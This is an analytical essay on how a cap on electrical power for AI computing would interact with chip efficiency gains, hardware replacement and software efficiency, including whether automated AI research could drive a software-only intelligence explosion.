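# Power limits on AI hardware and the software-only intelligence explosion

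## The question and the concepts it needs

AI developers have made much of their progress by using more electricity every year. A power cap is a limit on the total electrical power available for AI computing, for one developer or for all of them. Under a cap, AI progress might stall for lack of computing power. It might continue more slowly, because engineers can still build chips that compute more per watt and write software that needs less computation. Or it might accelerate, if AI systems take over the research that improves AI software and each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

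AI systems already do a good part of that research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, in which the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But an automated researcher, meaning an AI system doing AI research that people would otherwise do, also needs chips and power. Starting another thousand copies of a model therefore takes data-centre capacity away from other uses, whereas hiring another person does not.

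### Three uses of one supply

Training compute is the computing power used in the runs that produce a finished model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent run for a leading model at around 10^26 arithmetic operations. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, including the many that fail. It is a substantial expense, since final training runs took less than a quarter of the spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Inference compute is used after training, both to answer customers' questions and to run the automated researchers.

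Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, judged in 2025 that the three uses took roughly equal shares of power. Those shares can change. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, explains that owners can move a training cluster to other work when a run ends and seldom leave such expensive machines idle. Under a cap, extra power for one use therefore has to come from another. Running automated researchers leaves less power for the experiments they design, and both leave less for training their successors.

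### Effective compute as a product of three factors

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Physical computing power is itself a product: the watts supplied, times the operations per second that the hardware performs for each watt. So

effective compute = power × computation per watt × software efficiency.

Software efficiency is a ratio here. If this year's methods reach a given performance with a quarter of the computation that last year's methods needed, it has risen fourfold. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, provided that one measures growth in doublings per year (or continuously):

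growth of effective compute = growth of power + growth of computation per watt + growth of software efficiency.

A cap that stops all growth in power sets the first term on the right to zero but does not directly change the other two.

EPRI estimates that the computing capacity of installed Nvidia chips grows roughly 2.3-fold a year and computation per watt 1.4-fold, so the power they use grows about 1.64-fold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that software efficiency doubles roughly every six months. That is the midpoint between a doubling time of about eight months for the efficiency of training language models and the roughly four months it takes for the cost of running them to halve.

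| | Yearly multiplier | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.64 | 0.71 |
| Computation per watt | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| Software efficiency | 4 | 2.00 |
| Effective compute, power growing | 9.2 | 3.20 |
| Effective compute, power capped | 5.6 | 2.49 |

In this example the cap cuts the growth rate of effective compute by a little over a fifth, but effective compute still grows 5.6-fold in a year. Because the loss compounds, after five years effective compute is about 5,500 times its starting level with the cap and about 65,000 times without it, a twelvefold gap. To offset the cap, software efficiency would have to double every 4.4 months instead of every six.

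The weak assumption here is that the other two terms keep their old values. Under a cap, a more efficient chip helps only when it replaces an older one, so owners have to scrap working hardware to benefit. The software term is even less certain, and most of the dispute over power caps and AI progress is about it. Researchers made their past software gains while their supply of experimental compute was growing, and they may make fewer if that supply stays flat. If the doubling time for software rose to two years, effective compute would only about double each year. If automated researchers cut it to three months, effective compute would grow 22-fold a year, much faster than in the uncapped case above.

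### Kinds of power cap

A power cap can stop growth or only slow it. Suppose that AI computing draws 10 GW today. Under a strict cap, it still draws 10 GW in five years. Under a looser cap, supply grows, but more slowly than developers would like. At 20% a year, it reaches about 25 GW in five years, compared with nearly 120 GW at the 1.64-fold annual pace. Supply could also stay at 10 GW for most of the period and then jump to 25 GW when several delayed projects connect at once.

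The last two cases end with the same number of watts, but they affect research very differently. During a pause, researchers can keep collecting methods tested only at modest scale, and after the jump they can apply all of them on much more hardware. Power tends to arrive in large increments. Ostrovsky gives the example of a Meta data centre whose first phase, due in early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 GW, about the peak consumption of Seattle.

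The effect of a cap also depends on who is under it. Epoch AI has found that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, so if the world's total supply froze, a single developer could keep growing for a while by outbidding everyone else. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025. A developer that started with a tenth of the total and grew at that rate would need about two years to absorb the rest. If the cap applied to only one developer, that company would fall behind or rent capacity from others, while its rivals carried on as before.

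A power limit at one site is weaker than either, because developers can spread a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has already done. The largest US power plant can generate around 7 GW, and the record capacity for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the largest sites may eventually need more power than any one plant can supply.

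### Why a cap is plausible

Electricity figures come in two units. Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate of supply at a given moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy used over time. One gigawatt drawn for a whole year is about 8.8 TWh.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) estimates that all US data centres, for AI and everything else, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That equals a constant draw of about 22 GW. The report's central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives a similar range, 9% to 17%, depending on how many planned projects open.

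AI's own share is harder to estimate. One often-repeated projection, that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030, appears in *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Horton quotes the numbers correctly, but they are uncertain. They come from the 2025 white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI. Several estimates suggested about 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide, and the white paper assumed that half of it was in the United States. The 2030 figure extends growth of 60–70% a year and again takes half of the result. Other methods in the white paper give 30 to 70 GW. The white paper did not model limits on supply, so these projections don't show how much power utilities can deliver.

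The starting point is also out of date. Epoch AI now estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW worldwide. This is a rough upper estimate, since it assumes that every chip runs at full power and multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover cooling and other equipment. Even so, if half of that were in the United States, it would be 15 GW, three times the figure Horton quotes. Epoch AI's partial count of sites also supports a higher figure. The 99 AI data centres it tracks, most of them in the United States, have 15.7 GW of capacity for computing equipment alone, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. Ostrovsky writes that, on current trends, US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade.

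Projections for 2035 differ widely. Horton repeats the tenfold growth for another five years and arrives at 500 GW. BloombergNEF expects 194 GW for all US data centres, with nearly half of that for AI, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. The AI portion is about a fifth of Horton's figure, and much of the gap arises because Horton extends a growth curve while BloombergNEF counts what people are likely to build.

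Power supply is growing slowly. Since 2000, power to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). An executive at the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss their planned dates. In November 2026 voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Horton reports that large gas turbines and high-voltage transformers now commonly take five years or more to arrive. By April, builders had started on only a third of the 12 GW of data-centre campuses due in 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that Horton cites. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to make up about half of all growth in US electricity demand to 2030, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate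 rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). By November the agency thought power production and distribution were barely keeping up, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026).

Ostrovsky makes a respectable case, however, that American power supply will probably keep pace. Electricity costs little compared with the chips it powers, so companies that can afford the chips can also afford to pay heavily for power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Data centres could also free up 76 GW on the existing grid by partly shutting down at times of peak demand, which would cut their yearly consumption by only 0.25%.

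These points are stronger evidence against a permanent ceiling than against a shortage lasting some years. Manufacturers will respond to high prices by building more transformer factories, but those factories won't supply transformers by next spring, and Horton doubts that the quick workarounds scale from hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts. The power supply looks much more likely to grow more slowly, or to pause and then jump, than to stop growing permanently. The strict cap is still worth studying because it isolates what chips and software can do without more power.

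### The software intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Sixty years later, in an essay for Forethought, Eth and Davidson worked out a version that needs no new hardware. They asked what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed constant.

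A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through software alone, with hardware and human labour held fixed. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with a much larger automated workforce would give a one-off boost to the pace of progress under almost any assumptions, but the pace might then fall back as the easy discoveries run out. For an explosion, the pace must keep rising, which requires each doubling of research input to more than double software efficiency.

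AI can improve AI through hardware as well as software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. The table gives the paper's estimates, which the paper describes as very rough. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column matches each loop to the three-factor formula.

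| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute | Factor it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude | Software efficiency |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude | Computation per watt |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth | Power in use |

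The software loop alone would produce a software intelligence explosion. Adding the chip technology loop would produce what Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops together would produce a full-stack explosion. They expect AI to automate the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and the labs already have the data on how it is done.

A power cap affects these loops unequally. It nearly stops the chip production loop, because extra chips are of little use without power to run them. The chip technology loop can continue through designs that do more computation per watt, although the gains arrive over many months as new chips replace old ones. The software loop needs no additional power, provided that the existing supply can support both the automated researchers and their experiments. Eth and Davidson's thought experiment is stricter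 than a power cap in one respect, because it also freezes the chips. If software progress could accelerate on a frozen stock of chips, it could also accelerate under a power cap, and any gains in computation per watt would add to it.

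## How much more computation a fixed power supply can yield

The amount of computation a fixed power supply can yield depends on both the AI chips and everything around them. Most of the electricity entering an AI data centre doesn't reach the AI chips. Epoch AI traced the losses at peak load for a site that uses Nvidia's GB200 systems. Cooling, lighting and power conversion raise the site's draw to 1.4 times what the computing equipment uses. Network switches and management machines add 14% to the power used by the servers. Inside the servers, ordinary processors, storage and data links add 53% to the power used by the AI chips. Together, these factors make the site's draw 2.44 times that of its AI chips, so the chips get about 41% of the supply.

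| Stage | Share of site power | At a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Site connection | 100% | 1,000 MW |
| All computing equipment | 71% | 714 MW |
| Servers | 63% | 627 MW |
| AI chips | 41% | 410 MW |

A joule is one watt for one second, so a chip's operations per second for each watt are the same thing as its operations per joule. The site's useful output is then

useful operations per second = site power × share reaching the chips × peak operations per joule × utilisation,

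where utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that real work achieves.

Take Rubin, Nvidia's current generation. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which means that each number takes up eight binary digits. The rack draws about 190 kW at the lower of its two power settings, according to the trade site Hashrate Index. If the chips take the same share of that power as in a GB200 server, they perform about 10^13 operations per joule. (At the higher setting, 230 kW, the figure would be about a sixth lower.) With utilisation at 65%, a 1 GW site delivers

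10^9 W × 0.41 × 10^13 operations per joule × 0.65 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 operations per second.

At that rate, it would perform 10^26 operations, the size of a recent leading training run, in a little over ten hours. Nvidia's specification lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW "AI factory", which scales to a peak of 7 × 10^21 operations per second for 1 GW, compared with 4.1 × 10^21 here. But the specification allows only 2.5 kW per chip, less than each chip's 2.6 kW share of a 190 kW rack, so the 100 MW can hardly include cooling at full load.

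The 65% comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an openly available language model. It applies when arithmetic limits speed. Often memory is the limit instead, because a model writing an answer must read its stored parameters again at each step. In those phases, the chips reached only 30% of their rated memory speed, and much of the arithmetic hardware sat idle. Training has a different source of loss. Google kept 93% of its training time productive for Gemini 2.5, and the rest probably went to problems such as hardware failures and recovery.

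### How fast chips are improving

Like EPRI, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the yearly gain in computation per watt at about 40%, which would double efficiency in about two years. But the same overview gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean a gain of 29% a year. The slower figure matches one that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu cite in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, so the two figures may describe different number formats.

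Data on whole sites support the faster rate. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Dividing one trend by the other implies that computing capacity per watt grows 43% a year.

Google's chips have improved at a similar rate. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a 29-fold rise in peak operations per watt between 2017 and 2025, or 53% a year. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of two, and without it the rate is 40%. Progress was very uneven, with efficiency rising 6% between the 2021 and 2023 generations and more than fivefold in the next two years. In practice that last gain was smaller, as Google's emissions from electricity fell only 3.7-fold for each operation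 the chips actually performed.

Nvidia's recent gains in energy efficiency depend heavily on the number format. Its H100, from 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and about twice as many 8-bit operations. By the estimate above, Rubin performs 3.6 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of 38% a year over four years. It performs only 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule, a gain of 13% a year.

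### Which sources of gain are running out

The 40% can only be split roughly among its causes, because a new chip usually combines several changes. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grow by around 20% a year, and that specialised matrix circuits and lower precision add further gains. These gains are in speed per chip, though, and come partly from chips that draw more power.

Lower precision is the source of gains closest to running out. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Developers who still work in 8-bit can double the peak speed they get from Rubin by moving to 4-bit, but only once. If chips then improved only as fast as Nvidia's have in 16-bit, growth would drop from 40% a year to 13%. That seems too pessimistic, because Google's chips have improved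 much faster at fixed precision and Nvidia chose to devote its circuits to the smaller formats.

Shrinking transistors now improves energy efficiency less than it used to. Much of a chip's energy goes into charging the wires between transistors, and that energy rises with the length of the wire, its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues show that capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007, and the semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap projects no improvement for 15 years. The roadmap projects that transistor spacing will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and that voltage will fall from roughly 0.7 to 0.6 volts. Together those changes would cut the energy of charging a wire by a factor of 1.7, equal to 19 months of improvement at the trend rate of 40% a year.

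Specialised circuits save energy by using fewer transistors for control and more for arithmetic. Google's first AI chip did 30 times as much work per watt as the graphics chips of its day, but that gain can't be repeated because every AI chip now has matrix circuits. Some overhead remains, however. Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, whereas the H100 has roughly ten times as many for each 16-bit operation it can perform at once, even assuming that only a third of the chip serves that format. Designers could close part of that gap, but the resulting chips would do fewer kinds of work.

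Reducing the energy spent on fetching data from memory could save more. In the energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and fetching a single bit from main memory uses about 5 picojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching the next. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, concludes that moving data dominates the energy used in running language models and that a chip's peak operations per watt do not predict how much energy it will use.

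Chipmakers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth. Over eight years, the peak speed of each Google chip rose a hundredfold and its memory bandwidth tenfold. Nvidia's GB300 system has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth, so work limited by memory bandwidth gains little. But the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, whose index counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Peak arithmetic may therefore understate how much new chips add to the capacity to run automated researchers.

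The potential gains outside the chips are smaller. Removing every overhead in the table would multiply the chips' share of the power by 2.44, but no real site could do that. Perfect cooling and power systems alone would multiply it by 1.4. Rubin racks accept cooling water at 45°C, which removes the need for chillers in most climates, so new sites may already have part of this gain. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the big historical saving came from moving computers out of inefficient company server rooms into modern data centres, and that the AI labs started in them.

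### Replacing chips at a full site

A site already using all its power must remove an old chip to add a new one, so these gains arrive only as fast as owners replace their hardware. Owners would seldom replace chips to save on electricity. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its price in 2023. Under a power cap, the extra computation a better chip could do with the same power matters much more than the electricity bill.

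A 1 GW site shows how the pace of replacement affects the result. The 410 MW that reaches the chips would run about 590,000 H100s, which would cost $20 billion at their release price of $34,000 each. That is plausible given Epoch AI's figure of $35 billion for the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's entire 1.1 GW site at New Carlisle. Later chips cost more each, but power use per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, so refilling the site should cost about $20 billion each time, plus any new servers and networking.

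Suppose all the chips are new at the start, each year's chips are 40% more efficient than the previous year's, and overheads and utilisation stay the same. The table gives the site's computing power as a multiple of its starting level for four replacement rates, measured by the power the chips draw.

| End of year | None | A fifth each year | A third each year | All each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
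| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Year 5, if chips improve 20% a year | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chip spending per year | $0 | $4 billion | $7 billion | $20 billion |

Replacing a third of the chips each year takes the site from 2.7 × 10^21 useful operations per second to about 1.1 × 10^22 over five years. That is growth of 32% a year, less than the 40% at which the chips themselves improve, because some of the hardware is always a year or two old. Replacing all the chips once, at the end of year five, reaches the same 5.4-fold level as replacing them all every year, at a fifth of the cost. But the site would run on its original chips until then, which makes this a poor choice for a developer racing competitors.

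Companies currently replace chips more slowly than in the faster columns. Jouppi and colleagues assume a six-year life for Google's chips when they calculate emissions. According to Epoch AI, a typical chip design is last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release, and is then used for other work. If only one company were under a power cap, it could sell its old chips to firms with spare power, but under a worldwide cap most of them would be scrap.

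Chip factories could support fairly fast replacement worldwide. If the total power of AI chips sold, which reached 30 GW by the end of 2025, had been growing at EPRI's rate of 1.64-fold a year, sales in 2025 came to nearly 12 GW. At that rate, factories could replace all 30 GW in about two and a half years. Output has grown since, although nearly all of it passes through TSMC, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. Whether companies would pay for replacement is harder to predict. A company that buys chips for a new site expects extra revenue from all of them, while one that refits a full site gains only the difference in revenue between the new chips and the old.

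A power cap would not make better chips arrive sooner. Designing, making and installing an AI chip takes two to three years, so engineers would already have designed the chips available in the first years of a cap. Some older data centers would also need work to house Rubin racks, which require liquid cooling throughout.

### Physical limits

Almost all present chips use CMOS, short for complementary metal-oxide semiconductor, the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become by adding up the two main energy costs of an operation:

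energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches and a supply of 0.1 to 0.6 volts for a 4-bit operation. They then drew values at random from those ranges many times, which produced a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. After an adjustment for precision, that is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in each direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

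Rubin has not brought efficiency much closer to the limit. Using the power estimate above, its efficiency would still have to rise about 230-fold in 4-bit arithmetic and 125-fold in 16-bit to reach the central figure. If efficiency improves 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years.

A deeper limit applies to any machine that discards information, whatever its materials. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat,

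E = k T ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^−21, which is the value without the factor ln 2. The slip has no real effect on their result, because they assume that a reliable switch needs at least ten times the minimum.)

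Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate how far chip technology could improve. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, leaving room for roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's figure of six orders for the chip technology loop comes from this estimate. Because Forethought measures chip technology in operations per joule, all of that gain would be available under a power cap.

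The first two of those orders of magnitude are reasonably well supported, since they come from Ho and colleagues' work on CMOS. The other four or so have much weaker support, and Forethought calls the essay a rough research note. The allowance of ten erasures is a guess about an ideal circuit, and real multipliers discard many more bits. Even in Ho and colleagues' most favourable case, with 30 switches per 4-bit operation and each switch using about ten times Landauer's minimum, the ceiling for 8-bit work is around 3 × 10^17 operations per joule. That is a hundred times lower than Forethought's ceiling and about 4.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips, and it excludes the energy used by the wires.

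Some engineers hope to avoid the limits of wires by using optical links or devices that calculate inside the memory, both of which Ho and colleagues excluded. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets out a programme for chips beyond digital CMOS that would use 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). At its 8-bit peak, Rubin already uses about 100 femtojoules per operation, so reaching 1 femtojoule would be a hundredfold gain, which is still no more than CMOS itself might eventually achieve.

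Reversible computing is the only known way past Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it erases nothing and has no minimum heat to release. Engineers would charge and discharge the circuit gradually and recover most of the energy, whereas an ordinary chip turns it all into heat. Slower switching loses less energy, but the machine would then need many more chips to do the same work in the same time. This could be worthwhile where power is scarce and chips are cheap, but CMOS hardware would need a substantial redesign, particularly to control differences in signal timing. Forethought's six orders of magnitude don't include gains from reversible computing.

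None of these limits would matter much during a power shortage of a few years. Even ten years of growth at 40% a year would be a 29-fold increase, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is within the central estimate for ordinary CMOS. The end of gains from lower precision and the cost of replacing hardware would affect a site with capped power long before its chips reached the CMOS limit.

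## What software progress has achieved on unchanged hardware

Better chips could raise the computation available from a fixed power supply by perhaps 30–40% a year. Software gains look larger, but most estimates come from years when developers were also adding hardware. Running older and newer programs on the same machine better isolates the gains from software.

### Old and new programs on the same computer

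An estimate published on the forum LessWrong in 2020 put the gain from better chess algorithms at about two orders of magnitude. By that estimate, the modern program Stockfish on a 1994 desktop PC would match Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a fuller experiment with SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true and have many industrial uses. They tested three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

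| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. Updating only the software added 41 solved problems and updating only the hardware added 27, but updating both added 138, so about half of the combined gain required both. Fichte and colleagues caution that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

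The experiment holds hardware fixed only while the programs run. The people who wrote the 2019 solvers had spent two decades testing ideas on increasingly fast computers. Under a power cap, AI researchers would lose much of that growth in compute.

### Training a small language model on one server

Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible on one type of server. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* sets the task, which is to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The target matches the loss that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

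The first entry took 45 minutes. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, by which point the time had fallen to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup in under two years. Because the server is the same and its power draw is roughly constant, the energy per run fell by about the same factor.

Most of this speedup came early. The record was down to three minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. From January 2025 to March 2026 the time roughly halved, a gain of about 1.9-fold a year. In METR's breakdown, techniques imported directly from papers and software libraries account for 6.7-fold of the total, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6-fold. Progress slowed because the early contestants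 were mostly catching up with research that others had already done, often at organisations with far more hardware.

Further gains now take a lot of work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students tried a couple of dozen changes and cut the training time by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, in May 2026. Contestants had tuned the existing code so thoroughly that almost any replacement made it worse. Several new optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training) failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than a record run now lasts. They might have worked on a larger model that trains for longer.

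Over a longer period the gains are larger, but the estimates disagree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This matches a 707-fold estimate by Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's co-authors. METR reports Whitfill's estimate alongside one by Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, that the cost fell about 75-fold.

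Whitfill and Gundlach agree fairly well that better software has reduced the number of arithmetic operations needed by 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in seven years. They disagree about how much better programs now use the chip. Whitfill's figure includes gains from the switch to 16-bit arithmetic and from FlashAttention, a technique that cuts memory traffic. Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates that such gains were about 2.25-fold before 2024 and only 1.1-fold since, though he calls the earlier data noisy. A commenter on the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that the share of peak chip speed achieved in large training runs varied less than twofold over six years, which favours the smaller estimate.

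The smaller estimate is also safer to use for a power cap, because lower precision already counts towards computation per watt, and including it in software efficiency would count it twice. Karpathy's own figures, quoted by Willison (2026), also support the smaller estimate. The cost of training GPT-2 fell from $43,000 to $73, nearly 600-fold, but on much newer chips. Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell roughly tenfold, which leaves about 60-fold for everything else. A gain of 60- to 75-fold over seven years is about 1.8-fold a year.

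### Estimates for larger models

Nobody runs a contest like this for frontier models, so researchers have to infer efficiency from published results. The best-known attempt is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula to hundreds of models:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β.

Here L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the number of parameters and the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, would have had, the difference counts as an improvement in algorithms.

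On this estimate, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year and 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers found no sign that progress was speeding up or slowing down, according to MIT CSAIL, where some of them worked. But later models also had much larger training budgets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of new ideas from that of scale. Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten, which would lower the rate to about twofold a year.

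Other estimates are higher. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes cites a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process of making a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The worked example in the opening section uses a fourfold rate, which lies between those two.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Estimates for the whole process also include later training that teaches models to follow instructions and reason through problems. One estimate equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. This saves power during training, but reasoning models use more power afterwards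 because they do much more computation for each answer. The recent estimates also rest on weaker data, because AI companies have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024.

### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from the individual innovations behind it. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs an amount of computation C to reach some loss, and a new method needs only C / f(C), the gain is f(C). Earlier studies had usually treated the gain as a single number, but here it can vary with the size of the run.

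Researchers took a small modern language model and undid its improvements one at a time, including its optimiser, its learning-rate schedule and its method of recording word order. Most of these improvements gave a gain of less than twofold. All the tested changes together, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer replaced it from 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

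They then included estimates from other papers for changes they hadn't tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. The combined gain was 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. Once they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, which they put at 1.9, the results followed simple power laws:

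transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067.

The transformer's loss falls faster as its computation, C, grows, so its advantage widens. Setting the two losses equal shows that the advantage is proportional to C^0.39, where 0.39 is 0.093/0.067 − 1. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. A transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so those improvements seem to be worth about the same at any size.

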